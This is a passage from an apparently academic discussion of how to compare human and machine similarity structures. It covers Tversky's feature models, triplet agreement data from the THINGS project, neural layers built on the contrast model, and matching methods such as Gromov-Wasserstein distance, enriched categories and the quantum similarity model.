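The symmetry results are weaker evidence than they look. For the textures and faces, they suggest that cycles among three items are unlikely, but they can't rule out an asymmetry that comes from one number per item. For the discs, the method nearly guarantees the result. Suppose people pick *x*, *y* and *z* as the odd one out *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ times. Picking *z* counts as judging *y* closer than *z* to *x*, and picking *y* counts as judging *z* closer than *y* to *x*. The forbidden cycle would require *n*₃ > *n*₂, *n*₁ > *n*₃ and *n*₂ > *n*₁, which can't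 all be true.

A researcher could calculate the same indices for a machine that answers the same questions. The human and machine data should have a similar number of answers per comparison, because more answers push the indices further from their starting values. In simulations, asking each question twice before moving on was usually the most efficient way to test symmetry and additive trees, though detecting subtle violations took eight or more repetitions.

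### How often people are inconsistent

A rank order requires transitive judgments. If a person finds one pair more alike than a second, and the second more alike than a third, they should also find the first more alike than the third. In experiments where people compared pairs of objects rotating on a screen, 4 per cent of triplets were intransitive. When people learned names for the objects and then compared them from memory, 8 per cent were. Random answers would produce 25 per cent, since two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle.

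Most of these judgments therefore fit an order, at least for objects of this kind. The remaining cycles could come from careless answers or near-ties, or from changes in what people compared, as the reliable cycles described earlier did. Only repeated answers from the same person can distinguish these causes.

### Agreement on the odd one out

The largest set of human triplet judgments comes from the THINGS project. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), it contains 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people, who picked the odd one out from sets of three photographs covering 1,854 objects in total. To get a vision model's answer, researchers compare its internal states for the three photographs, find the most similar pair and count the remaining photograph as the odd one out.

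Guessing gives 33 per cent agreement, and even a perfect model would fall well short of 100 per cent because people disagree with one another. To estimate the highest achievable agreement, the THINGS researchers collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 random triplets. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports the result as 67.22 per cent, which is about how often a model would match a person's answer if it always gave the most common human answer.

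Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained a vision model on the THINGS choices. The model correctly predicted 61.7 per cent of choices it had not seen, against a ceiling they put at 66.67 per cent. This is about 85 per cent of the way from guessing to the ceiling. They then used the model to label many new triplets and trained other vision models on the labels.

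They then tested the models on a new set of human choices called Levels. Some of its triplets contain very different things, some contain members of one category, and others test the boundary between categories.

| Triplets | Agreement before training | After training | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Members of one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |

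Before the additional training, models that classify images or match them with captions already scored between 82 and 94 per cent at category boundaries, around the human benchmark of 89. The additional training helped most with broad distinctions. For example, a model that might have put lizards near plants because of their colour and texture put them near other animals after the training. Two of Google's multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models that lacked this training, but did clearly worse than the models that had it.

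Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the models with the majority answer for each triplet. Individual people often depart from the majority, so a model can score above the human benchmark without being more humanlike than people. Agreement with the majority also doesn't measure how divided people were, so the researchers checked whether the models were less certain about triplets that took people longer. For triplets of very different things, the rank correlation between model uncertainty and human response time rose from at most 0.18 before training to about 0.5 afterwards.

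High agreement after this training shows that a network can acquire much of the human order. It is weaker evidence that networks arrive at that order on their own. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* provides a more independent test. It split the dimensions of each of 162 models into a half that many models share and a half more specific to that model. The shared half predicted 42 per cent of human choices and the specific half 37 per cent, both much closer to guessing than to the ceiling.

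Agreement can also depend on how the researcher asks for similarity judgments. In an older test of GPT-3, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) fitted one space to the model's triplet answers and another to its pairwise ratings. The triplet space explained 80 per cent of the variance in distances estimated from human triplets, and the ratings space explained 14 per cent. A good match on triplets may therefore not carry over to other measures of similarity, even for the same model and items.

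Triplet agreement leaves most of Tversky's challenge untested because the odd-one-out task can't test symmetry or the triangle inequality. Context effects are the only violations he described that the task could reveal, and an apparent context effect may not be a real one. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of tomato and milk, which people might pair when the third item is a table but not when it is wine. A single fixed set of similarity scores can produce both answers if milk is more like wine than like tomato.

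The THINGS scores suggest that context matters little for random triplets. The model that reached 61.7 per cent used one fixed set of similarities, so taking account of context could raise agreement by at most about 5 points, the distance to the ceiling. But random triplets rarely contain the closely matched options that Tversky used, so context could matter more in other sets.

A stricter test would be to look for cycles across triplets. Suppose most people pick *c* as the odd one out of *a*, *b* and *c*, *d* out of *a*, *c* and *d*, and *b* out of *a*, *b* and *d*. They have treated *a*–*b* as more alike than *a*–*c*, *a*–*c* as more alike than *a*–*d*, and *a*–*d* as more alike than *a*–*b*. No fixed table of similarities can produce these majorities.

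The THINGS data are too sparse to test for cycles, since 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion triplets and the 4.7 million choices cover less than 0.5% of them. A set of 20 objects has only 1,140 triplets, so 25 answers to each would take 28,500 trials. A researcher could then check whether the majority choices form more cycles than random error would produce if the answers came from a fixed table of similarities. A vision model whose answers come from fixed similarities can't produce cycles, but a language model that answers each triplet separately can.

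## Matching by features

A machine with symmetric distances can't match directed judgments, even if the researcher compares only rank orders. Tversky's contrast model can produce directed judgments because it represents each item as a set of weighted features instead of a point. If experiences have such features, the experience of orange might share some with the experience of red and others with that of yellow. A person and a machine would then have the same structure if the features of their experiences overlapped in the same way.

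### What a feature match preserves

Suppose a researcher pairs each human item *a*, with features *A*, with a machine item *a′*, with features *A′*. The simplest requirement is that the pairing preserves the total salience of the shared features and of the distinctive ones:

*f′(A′∩B′)* = *k·f(A∩B)* and *f′(A′−B′)* = *k·f(A−B)* for every *a* and *b*

The constant *k* allows for different units. If the person and the machine also have the same weights θ, α and β, their similarities agree in both directions, apart from the units.

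A stricter definition also pairs the features. Each human feature needs a machine counterpart that has the same weight and belongs to the corresponding items. The two definitions can disagree, as in this example with three items and features of salience 1:

- Person: *a* and *b* share one feature, *a* and *c* share another, and *b* and *c* share a third.
- Machine: all three items share one feature, and each has one of its own.

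In both systems, every item has two features and shares one of them with each other item. The contrast model therefore gives the same similarities for both, whatever the weights. But the features can't correspond one to one, because only the machine has a feature that all three items share. Judgments of pairs can't reveal this difference, which matters to a structuralist who thinks that experiences consist of features, but not to one who thinks that pairwise similarities are the whole structure.

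### The representation theorem

Tversky derived the contrast model from five axioms about the order of people's similarity judgments:

- Matching: the similarity of *a* to *b* depends only on three components, which are the features they share, those that only *a* has and those that only *b* has.
- Monotonicity: adding shared features or removing distinctive ones increases similarity.
- Independence: if two pairs have the same value of one component, changing it in the same way for both doesn't alter which pair is more similar.
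- Solvability: the items are varied enough to provide any combination of components, and any level of similarity between two existing levels.
- Invariance: if two differences in salience are equal for one component, they are equal for the others.

Block letters illustrate monotonicity if each line is treated as a feature. E should be more similar to F than to I, because E and F share more lines. For independence, Tversky uses drawings of faces. Suppose the faces in one pair share a round outline, and those in another pair share a sharp outline. One face in the first pair smiles, one in the second frowns, and the other face in each pair has straight eyebrows. If the first pair seems more alike, replacing the straight eyebrows with curved ones in both pairs must not reverse the order.

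Tversky proves that if the axioms hold, one can choose a measure of salience *f* and weights θ, α and β so that the contrast model's similarities *S* rank all pairs as people do. Both *f* and *S* are interval scales, so only their zero and unit are arbitrary. He compares the result to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem about gambles, which derives numerical utilities from consistent preferences.

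The theorem provides weights for features that the researcher has to choose. If people's judgments break an axiom, the theory may be wrong or the researcher may have chosen the wrong features. Solvability can't hold for a finite set of items, because it requires pairs at every intermediate level of similarity. The order of judgments about 93 colours could therefore be compatible with many sets of weights. The theorem also doesn't show that salience adds up across features, because that requires further axioms.

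### The ratio model and the triangle inequality

Tversky also describes a ratio model, which keeps similarity between 0 and 1:

*S(a,b)* = *f(A∩B)* / [*f(A∩B)* + α*f(A−B)* + β*f(B−A)*]

The ratio model can also produce asymmetries. In the earlier example, a small country with 2 distinctive features and a large one with 6 share 4 features. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the similarity of the small country to the large one is 0.62, and the similarity of the large one to the small one is 0.53. But every item has a similarity of 1 to itself, so unlike the contrast model, the ratio model can't explain why people call some identical pairs "same" more often than others.

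Several older measures are special cases. With α = β = 1, similarity is the salience of the shared features divided by the salience of all the features that either item has. With α = β = ½, similarity is twice the salience of the shared features divided by the sum of the two items' saliences.

The choice between these two affects the triangle inequality. Suppose Jamaica has only the feature "Caribbean", Russia only "communist", and Cuba both. Taking 1 − *S* as the dissimilarity, the distances from Jamaica to Cuba, Cuba to Russia and Jamaica to Russia are

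- 0.5, 0.5 and 1 with α = β = 1, which satisfies the inequality
- 0.33, 0.33 and 1 with α = β = ½, which violates it

The two measures always put pairs in the same order, so ordinal data can't distinguish them.

Features are also less of an alternative to distances than they seem. Tversky cites a proof by Sattath that one can rewrite any symmetric contrast model with additive salience using only distinctive features:

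*S(a,b)* = λ − *g(A−B)* − *g(B−A)*

Here λ is a positive constant and *g* is a new set of weights. The sum *g(A−B)* + *g(B−A)* satisfies the triangle inequality, because any feature that separates *a* from *c* must also separate *a* from *b* or *b* from *c*. So when α = β, the judgments fit a metric, though not necessarily a Euclidean one. Features add to what a distance can describe mainly when the direction of comparison matters, when items differ in self-similarity, or when context changes the weights.

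### Finding the features

Researchers can find features by asking people to list them. Tversky had 48 people rate the similarity of all 66 pairs of 12 vehicles, from bus to sled. He gave another 40 people 70 seconds per vehicle to list its characteristics, and they produced 324 features, 100 of which applied to more than one vehicle. He then correlated the average ratings with the shared and distinctive features of each pair.

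| Measure | Shared features | Distinctive features | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 0.68 | −0.36 | 0.72 |
| Weighted by frequency of mention | 0.84 | −0.64 | 0.87 |

For each feature that two vehicles share, the weighted measure multiplies the proportion of people who listed it for one vehicle by the proportion who listed it for the other, then divides by the number of vehicles that have it. A feature that only two vehicles share therefore counts for more than one that most of them share. The correlation of 0.87 is impressive because the similarity ratings were not used to choose the features or their weights. When Tversky derived the weights from the ratings, the correlation rose to 0.94, partly because the model was fitted to the same ratings it was tested on.

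Listing features works less well for simple experiences. Someone might say that orange and red are both "reddish" or "warm", but these words may only restate that the two look alike.

Additive clustering instead infers features from the similarities. Navarro and Lee, in *Combining Dimensions and Features in Similarity-Based Representations*, give the formula

*s*ᵢⱼ = Σ *w*ₖ*m*ᵢₖ*m*ⱼₖ + *c*

where *m*ᵢₖ is 1 if item *i* has feature *k* and 0 otherwise, *w*ₖ is the feature's weight and *c* is a constant. Only shared features count, which is equivalent to a symmetric contrast model if all items are equally salient.

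They apply this to ratings from 1975 of how similar the digits 0 to 9 are as abstract numbers. In one solution with eight features, 3 and 9 share two because both are multiples of three (weight 0.331) and both are odd (0.216). Adding the constant of 0.148 gives a similarity of 0.695. The digits 8 and 9 share only the feature of being large (0.291), so with the same constant their similarity is 0.439.

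A graded version suits the odd-one-out choices from the THINGS project. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* describes a model that gives each object a value of zero or more on each dimension and penalises non-zero values, so that most are close to zero. The similarity of two objects is the product of their values on each dimension, summed over all dimensions. If each value on dimension *k* were either 0 or √*w*ₖ, the model would be additive clustering without the constant.

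Ruling out negative values also makes the dimensions easier to interpret. Rotating ordinary coordinates doesn't change any distance, so their axes have no special meaning. Most rotations would make some values negative, so the constraint rules them out. But neither additive clustering nor the graded version can reproduce asymmetries, because swapping the two items doesn't change the result of either formula.

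### Which items suit features

If features are nested, they form an additive tree, in which the distance between two items is the total weight of their distinctive features. Pruzansky, Tversky and Carroll (1982), in *Spatial Versus Tree Representations of Proximity Data*, compared such trees with two-dimensional Euclidean planes. They generated noisy artificial data from each kind of structure and fitted both models. The model that matched the source always fitted better, and the two models did about equally well on data from their own kind of structure. A better fit by one model is therefore evidence about the structure of the data.

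They also found that two properties help tell the structures apart. The first is the skewness of the distances. In a tree, most pairs are on different main branches, so most distances are long. The second is the proportion of elongated triangles, which have two long sides and one short one. When Pruzansky and colleagues fitted both models to about twenty real datasets, one model fitted clearly better than the other in most cases. A researcher could calculate the same two properties for people and a machine before deciding how to match them. But tree distances satisfy all the metric axioms, so a better fit by a tree is evidence against using a plane but not against using distances.

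Features can also represent continuous qualities, although many researchers prefer to represent colours and tones by dimensions. Tversky suggests that tones of increasing loudness could be represented by nested sets of features, and tones of different pitch by overlapping sets.

The same idea works for hues. Nine hues arranged in a circle can be represented by nine features that each cover four neighbouring hues. Adjacent hues then share three features, hues two steps apart share two, and so on down to zero at four steps. But a single angle could represent the same information as these nine features. For colour, a feature match therefore seems to have little advantage over a distance match unless it explains an asymmetry or a boundary between categories.

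### How much shared features count

Even if a person and a machine have the same features, they may weigh shared and distinctive ones differently. Gati and Tversky measured these weights in 1984 by adding a component *x*, such as glasses, to drawings or descriptions *p* and *q*:

- effect as a shared component: *C* = *s(px,qx)* − *s(p,q)*
- effect as a distinctive component: *D* = *s(p,q)* − *s(px,q)*
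- relative weight of the shared component: *W* = *C*/(*C* + *D*)

Across more than 50 components, *W* was above 0.5 for almost all verbal descriptions and below 0.5 for almost all pictures. For example, adding glasses to one of two pictured faces reduced their similarity more than adding glasses to both increased it.

Ritov, Gati and Tversky (1990), in *Differential Weighting of Common and Distinctive Components*, reproduced this with 88 students. When all components appeared together, the typical *W* was 0.94 for descriptions of people and 0.26 for drawings of landscapes and houses. In a symmetric contrast model where adding *x* changes nothing else, *W* = θ/(θ + α). These results would make θ about 16 times α for the descriptions but about a third of α for the drawings, so no single pair of weights could describe both.

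Ritov and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how well the parts of a stimulus fit together. *W* was 0.26 for written descriptions of dinners but 0.77 for snacks made up of assorted items, and it rose from 0.57 to 0.79 when they mixed unrelated pictures in the same display. They had no general measure of cohesiveness, so they judged for themselves which stimuli were more cohesive. The difference doesn't come simply from using words or pictures, since *W* did not differ significantly when they showed the same students' grades as histograms (0.39) and as lists (0.42).

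If a researcher shows people pictures but gives a language model written descriptions, a difference in *W* could come from the presentation. The people and the model should therefore judge stimuli in the same format where possible, and the researcher should compare *W* separately for each kind of stimulus. This measure doesn't work for single patches of colour, because one can't add a component to a hue and leave the rest of it unchanged.

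### Features as hypotheses

Where the weights come from is a further question. In *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (2001), Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths connect them to probabilities. Suppose someone learns that one berry, *x*, is poisonous and wonders about another, *y*. Each hypothesis *h* is a set of berries that might all be poisonous, such as all the red ones. The probability that *y* is poisonous is

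*p(y|x)* = Σ *p(h,x)* over sets containing both / Σ *p(h,x)* over sets containing *x*

If the sets are regions of a psychological space, this probability falls with distance roughly as in Shepard's law. If each set is a feature and its probability is the feature's salience, the formula becomes

*f(X∩Y)* / [*f(X∩Y)* + *f(X−Y)*]

This is the ratio model with a weight of 1 for the features only *x* has and 0 for those only *y* has. The theory therefore covers both Shepard's distance model and one version of Tversky's feature model.

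The psychologist Dedre Gentner objects that this version gets the direction of similarity wrong. When it measures the similarity of *y* to *x*, it has α = 0 and β = 1, but the focusing hypothesis requires α to be greater than β. For the countries above, the similarity of the large one to the small one would be 4/(4 + 2) = 0.67, and the reverse would be 4/(4 + 6) = 0.40. Tversky's ratings had the opposite asymmetry. Swapping the roles of *x* and *y* would correct this, but the researcher would need a reason for the swap other than the ratings.

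A structuralist also has to consider that these probabilities describe what a person expects to be true of *y*. Two people might expect different things of berries that look exactly the same to both of them.

### Neural networks with Tversky's formula

Most neural networks compare vectors by their inner product, which is symmetric. Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025), in *Tversky Neural Networks*, built layers that use the contrast model instead. The difficulty is that an item either has a feature or doesn't, whereas networks learn by making many small adjustments. Their solution represents each feature as a vector *v*ₖ. An item *a* has the feature if the inner product *a·v*ₖ is positive, and the size of the product measures how strongly it has it. Then

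- *f(A)* = Σ *a·v*ₖ over the features *a* has
- *f(A∩B)* = Σ Ψ(*a·v*ₖ, *b·v*ₖ) over the features both have
- *f(A−B)* = Σ *a·v*ₖ over the features only *a* has

The function Ψ combines two strengths into one, for instance by taking the smaller one or by multiplying them. In another version, *f(A−B)* covers features that both items have but that *a* has more strongly than *b*. The network learns the feature vectors along with θ, α and β.

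For example, suppose *a* has two features with strengths 2 and 1, and *b* has only the first, with strength 1. If Ψ takes the smaller value, θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, then the similarity of *a* to *b* is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the similarity of *b* to *a* is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The less salient item, *b*, is more similar to *a* than *a* is to *b*, as Tversky predicts.

A single layer of this kind can compute the XOR function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, while a single ordinary linear layer can't. Doumbouya and colleagues replaced the last layer of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. When they trained only that layer to identify bird species, accuracy rose from 36.0 to 44.9 per cent. When they trained the whole pretrained network, the scores were almost identical, at 83.6 and 83.7 per cent. The Tversky versions also had more parameters, which could explain some of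 the improvement.

They also put the layers into GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Some versions used the same vectors for input and predicted words.

| Starting point | Same word vectors | Ordinary GPT-2 | With Tversky layers | Change in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | no | 34.85 | 32.31 | +7.7% |
| Pretrained | yes | 19.99 | 20.46 | +20.2% |
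| Untrained | no | 134.06 | 117.59 | −28.5% |
| Untrained | yes | 136.04 | 125.86 | −34.8% |

The ordinary model has the best score overall. Each Tversky score is the best of roughly 200 combinations of settings on the same validation text, while the ordinary model has one score per row. Doumbouya and colleagues report no error bars for the large networks, so some of the smaller gains could come from choosing the best result.

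They call the approach psychologically plausible, but they didn't compare any network with human similarity judgments. Their evidence is that the formula comes from Tversky, that the learned features of handwritten digits look like pen strokes, and that α was greater than β after training, as in an example from the bird classifier. The last result fits the focusing hypothesis if the image is the subject and the learned prototype is the referent. But the network was learning to classify birds, and it never had to make the reverse comparison, with the prototype as the subject.

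A proper test would train the layer on human ratings of pairs in both orders, then use it to predict the ratings of new pairs. The competing model should combine distances with a bias for each item, since that can also produce asymmetries. If people's ratings are as close to symmetric as Aguilar and Medin found, allowing asymmetry may not improve the predictions at all.

### Whether the judgments determine the features

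The main objection to matching by features is that similarity judgments may not reveal which features people use. For example, Navarro and Lee fitted a model to judgments of digits that combines a dimension for size with a few features, while Tversky reports an analysis by Shepard and Arabie that used 19 features.

| Model of the digit similarities | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 78.6% |
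| One dimension and four features | 90.0% |
| Eight features | 90.9% |
| Nineteen features | 95% |

The models with four and eight features fit the human data about equally well, but their features differ. The eight-feature model represents size with groups such as {6, 7, 8, 9}, while the four-feature model uses a dimension instead. Only {2, 4, 8} and {3, 6, 9} appear in both models and among the nine strongest features of the 19-feature model. A machine could match people on one list of features and fail on the other, and the human data give little reason to prefer either list.

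More precise ratings wouldn't solve this. The three-item example shows that even perfect judgments in both directions can leave the features undetermined. Ten digits form only 45 pairs, but there are 1,023 non-empty groups of digits that could share a feature. The researcher therefore has to prefer some solutions to others, for instance those with fewer features.

The researcher also cannot avoid the choice by including every possible feature. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that every pair of distinguishable things would then share the same number of features. Consider cards that are red or blue and show a circle or a square. A red circle shares "red" with a red square but seems to share nothing with a blue square. But if logical combinations also count as features, the red circle and the blue square share "either a red circle or a blue square". If every such combination counts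 equally, all pairs of cards are equally similar, as in Goodman's argument about four things. A sensible starting list therefore helps only if there is a reason to exclude the combinations or give them less weight.

*On the similarity of features* (1988) argues that people identify features by judging similarity. To say that two faces share a smile, someone has to count two slightly different mouths as alike. If that is right, features can't be a more basic explanation of similarity. As noted earlier, a strict structuralist can't start from shared properties anyway.

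These arguments are less damaging when there is independent evidence for the features. In the vehicle study, one group listed features and another rated similarity, which avoided the circularity in the data. Gati and Tversky changed a known component and measured the effect. Neither method shows that the features are basic, but both yield predictions that could fail.

The researcher should infer the human and machine features separately, because choosing the solutions that agree best would inflate the match. It would also help to collect all the solutions that fit nearly as well as the best one and compare only the features that appear in most of them. The researcher can then test a machine feature by removing it. If the machine's internal state contains a feature for "multiple of three", removing it should make 3 less similar to 6 and 9 but leave its similarity to 2 and 4 almost unchanged,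 apart from any effect of the feature no longer distinguishing 3 from 2 and 4.

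## Matching with directed relations and other non-metric structures

A researcher can keep the direction of a comparison without deciding which features people use. The simplest way is to match two tables of directed dissimilarities without altering them. Enriched categories, the quantum model of similarity and transformation cost also constrain how the numbers in each table are related.

### Gromov-Wasserstein distance with direction kept

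The Gromov-Wasserstein sum compares the entries of two tables one at a time, so it still works when *a*–*b* and *b*–*a* differ. Chowdhury and Mémoli take the square root of the smallest possible sum and halve it to get a distance between the two systems:

*d(X,Y)* = ½ min over Γ of √[Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D′*ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ]

This version uses squared differences. Γ is again the amount of each item in one system that the researcher assigns to each item in the other.

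In this invented example, people and a machine each judge three items in both directions.

| Pair | People, forward | People, backward | Machine, forward | Machine, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| *b*, *c* | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| *a*, *c* | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the researcher averages the two directions, every pair in both systems has a dissimilarity of 2, so the match is perfect. Keeping the directions separate shows that the two systems have different patterns. The contrast model could produce the direction of people's asymmetries if *c* were the most salient item and *a* the least. The machine's asymmetries form a cycle, from *a* to *b* to *c* and back to *a*, which no ranking by salience can produce.

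If we match each item to the one with the same name, only the two entries for *a* and *c* differ, each by 2. The sum is (4 + 4)/9 = 0.89 and the distance is 0.47.

To check that no other assignment does better, the researcher can list the dissimilarities from each item to all three items, including itself. Sorted by size, the machine's list is 0, 1, 3 for every item. People's lists are 0, 1, 1 for *a*, 0, 1, 3 for *b*, and 0, 3, 3 for *c*. The lists for *a* and *c* each differ from the machine's by 2 in one of three places, which gives a mean squared difference of 4/3. The list for *b* is identical to the machine's. The average over the three items is 8/9, or 0.89. Chowdhury and Mémoli prove that the minimum can't be below this figure, so the assignment above is the best possible.

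They prove the same for lists of dissimilarities to each item. Their program calculated the bound for several hundred items in less than a minute on an ordinary processor. The bound is useful because a search for the best assignment can fail to find it. A bound above zero rules out a perfect match whatever the search finds, but a bound of zero doesn't show that one exists.

A machine that gave 2 for every pair in both directions would do better than the one in the table. All six entries would be off by 1, for a sum of 6/9 = 0.67. A machine with no asymmetry can therefore fit better than one with as much asymmetry as people but in the wrong pattern. A researcher should report how well a symmetric table fits, so readers can see whether the machine's asymmetries improve the fit.

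The distance is zero if the two systems are identical after merging duplicate items. With directed data, two items are duplicates only if they have the same dissimilarities to and from every other item, and the four dissimilarities within the pair (each item to itself and to the other) are equal. If two reds were duplicates in the human system, a machine with a single red of double weight could still match that system perfectly.

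Matching people with a machine on directed relations requires both to judge each pair in both orders. Kawakita and colleagues used one number per pair when they matched people with GPT-4, so their match ignored direction. Chowdhury and Mémoli tested their method for directed relations on simulated networks and on migration between countries. The method adds no parameters to fit if all items have equal weight, but it needs twice as much data.

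### Enriched categories

In mathematics, a category consists of objects and arrows between them. If one arrow leads from *a* to *b* and another from *b* to *c*, they combine into an arrow from *a* to *c*. Each object also has an arrow to itself. *Enriched category as a model of qualia structure* (Tsuchiya, Phillips and Saigo, 2022) treats experiences as the objects and the relations between them as the arrows.

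An ordinary arrow is either present or absent, which doesn't suit similarity. Le (2025), in *Enriched Categories Applied to Qualia Spaces*, gives the example of a threshold above which two colours count as similar. Green may be similar to turquoise, and turquoise to blue, without green being similar to blue. The arrow from green to blue that composition requires is then missing, so the colours don't form a category.

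An enriched category can give each arrow a value instead, such as a dissimilarity of zero or more. The two requirements then become

- identity: *d(a,a)* = 0
- composition: *d(a,c)* ≤ *d(a,b)* + *d(b,c)*

Composition is the triangle inequality applied to directed dissimilarities. Neither requirement implies that *d(a,b)* equals *d(b,a)*, so dissimilarities can be asymmetric. Two different items can also have zero dissimilarity. This structure can represent the asymmetry between North Korea and China, but not the dissimilarities among Jamaica, Cuba and Russia if they violate the triangle inequality.

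In the three-item example, people's judgments satisfy composition but the machine's don't, because *a* to *c* is 3 while the route through *b* is 1 + 1 = 2. Averaging the two directions would hide both this violation and the asymmetry.

Le also considers several rules other than addition for combining similarities between 0 and 1. Under each rule, the similarity of *a* to *c* must be at least as large as the result of combining the similarities of *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. The table shows what each rule requires when both of those similarities are 0.5.

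| Combining rule | Lowest similarity allowed for *a*–*c* |
|---|---|
| Minimum of the two | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.25 |
| Łukasiewicz: sum minus 1, but never below 0 | 0 |
| Drastic: 0 unless one of them is exactly 1 | 0 |

The product rule is the multiplicative triangle inequality, which Yearsley and colleagues tested on countries in 2017 and Epping and colleagues tested on colours. Their results are therefore also evidence about whether these judgments form an enriched category under that rule. The Łukasiewicz rule is equivalent to the ordinary triangle inequality for 1 − *s*, so the choice of rule matters in the same way as the choice of link function.

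The drastic rule comes close to dropping both symmetry and the triangle inequality, since it restricts the similarity of *a* to *c* only when *a* is perfectly similar to *b* or *b* is perfectly similar to *c*. Le's "enriched quivers" drop both completely. An enriched quiver is a set of items with a value for every ordered pair and no further conditions. Le proposes using it to store a person's answers to one or more questions, such as how cold or how angry one colour is compared with another. An enriched quiver with one number per ordered pair is one of Chowdhury and Mémoli's networks without the weights.

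The 2026 proposal by Lee-Youngzie and colleagues is less consistent on this point. They write that directed arrows can accommodate violations of both symmetry and the triangle inequality, but when they formally define their dissimilarity matrices, they assume symmetry for simplicity and don't require the triangle inequality. Enriched categories instead drop symmetry and keep the triangle inequality.

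One reason for a structuralist to keep composition is the Yoneda lemma, which Tsuchiya, Phillips and Saigo want to use. It implies that an object's relations to all objects identify it, apart from differences that the category doesn't capture. For dissimilarities, suppose every item *x* is as far from *a* as from *b*, so that *d(x,a)* = *d(x,b)*. Choosing *x* = *a* gives *d(a,b)* = *d(a,a)* = 0, and choosing *x* = *b* gives *d(b,a)* = 0, so the dissimilarity between the two items is zero in both directions.

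Composition gives the converse. If *a* and *b* are at zero dissimilarity in both directions, then *d(x,b)* ≤ *d(x,a)* and *d(x,a)* ≤ *d(x,b)*, so every item *x* is equally far from both. Without composition, two items could be at zero dissimilarity and still have different relations to a third. Le concludes that, for yes-or-no relations between two items, the lemma can identify experiences only if the relation is transitive and holds between every item and itself.

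The lemma identifies items within one system, so it doesn't show which machine state corresponds to which human experience. Mathematicians compare categories using functors. With dissimilarities as arrows, a functor is an assignment *f* that never increases a dissimilarity:

*d′(f(a), f(b))* ≤ *d(a,b)*

This condition is much too weak for a match, because a machine that treated all colours as identical would pass. A match also requires equal values for every ordered pair and a counterpart for every item, which is the same test as for two directed tables. Enriched categories therefore restrict what each system can be like, but they don't provide a stricter way to compare two systems.

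Researchers must also establish that experiences meet the restriction. The research foundation FQXi describes a project that would first test whether experiences and their relations satisfy the conditions for an enriched category, using web-based experiments to collect the many judgments needed.

An enriched category adds no parameters to fit once the combining rule is fixed. Noise can still produce violations of composition, and repairing them can distort the data. One repair replaces each dissimilarity with the length of the shortest route from the first item to the second. In the machine's table, this would lower the entry for *a* to *c* from 3 to 2. An entry of 5 would also become 2, so the repair can make two different tables identical.

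Because this repair can only lower dissimilarities, random errors don't cancel out. Among 93 colours, each pair has 91 possible detours through one other colour, and errors will make some of them too short. The repaired dissimilarities can therefore be too low even if the true ones satisfy composition.

### The quantum model of similarity

Emmanuel Pothos, Jerome Busemeyer and Jennifer Trueblood proposed the quantum model in 2013. As noted earlier, this model of judgment borrows only the mathematics of quantum physics. A vector of length 1, called the state and written ψ, represents what a person is thinking. Each item is a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. To compare *A* with *B*, the model projects the state onto *A*, which means finding the closest point in *A*, and then projects that point onto *B*. The similarity is the squared length of what remains:

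*Sim(A,B)* = ‖*P*_B *P*_A ψ‖²

Here *P*_A and *P*_B are the projections onto *A* and *B*. Suppose the state lies in a plane at 0 degrees, *A* is a line at 30 degrees and *B* is a line at 60 degrees. Each projection onto a line multiplies the squared length by the squared cosine of the angle, so the similarities are

- *A* to *B*: cos² 30° × cos² 30° = 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56
- *B* to *A*: cos² 60° × cos² 30° = 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19

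The asymmetry arises because the state is closer to *A*. If the state were at 45 degrees, halfway between the lines, both similarities would be 0.70.

People presumably think of prototypes more readily than variants, so the state should be closer to the prototype. The model then predicts that the prototype is more similar to the variant than the variant is to the prototype, the opposite of what Rosch found. Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues acknowledge this problem in *Towards a Quantum Probability Theory of Similarity Judgments* (2015). They also cite a 2002 study by Polk and colleagues that produced asymmetries in simple perceptual stimuli by showing some more often than others. These cases matter most for sensory experience, where people may know no more about one stimulus than another.

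The model does better with countries. It gives an item more dimensions if people know more about it, so China could be a plane and North Korea a line. *Progress and current challenges with the quantum similarity model* points out that the dependence on the order of the projections is quantum, but using subspaces isn't in itself. The researcher also assumes that the state is neutral, meaning that its projections onto the two countries have equal squared length.

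Suppose the Korean line is at 45 degrees to the Chinese plane. When the comparison starts with Korea, the second projection halves the squared length. When it starts with China, the projected state lies somewhere in the plane, at least 45 degrees from the Korean line, so the second projection removes at least half of the squared length. With a neutral state, Korea is therefore at least as similar to China as China is to Korea.

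The size of the asymmetry depends on which neutral state the researcher chooses.

| Squared length of the state's projection onto either country | Korea to China | China to Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |

The angle between the countries is the same in every row. Yearsley and colleagues accept that neutrality leaves much about the state undetermined. They add that one could require the state to be neutral at the end of the comparison instead of the beginning, which reverses the order of the projections. The predicted asymmetry would then reverse too.

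Yearsley and colleagues also discuss the objection that dividing each similarity by the squared length left after the first projection can remove the asymmetry. In the two-dimensional example, this gives 0.56/0.75 = 0.75 in one direction and 0.19/0.25 = 0.75 in the other. They reply that perceived similarity should depend on how likely a person is to think of the first item at all. But then, at least when the items are lines, the asymmetry reflects how readily something comes to mind. As with the contrast model, a structuralist could still treat likeness between the experiences as symmetric.

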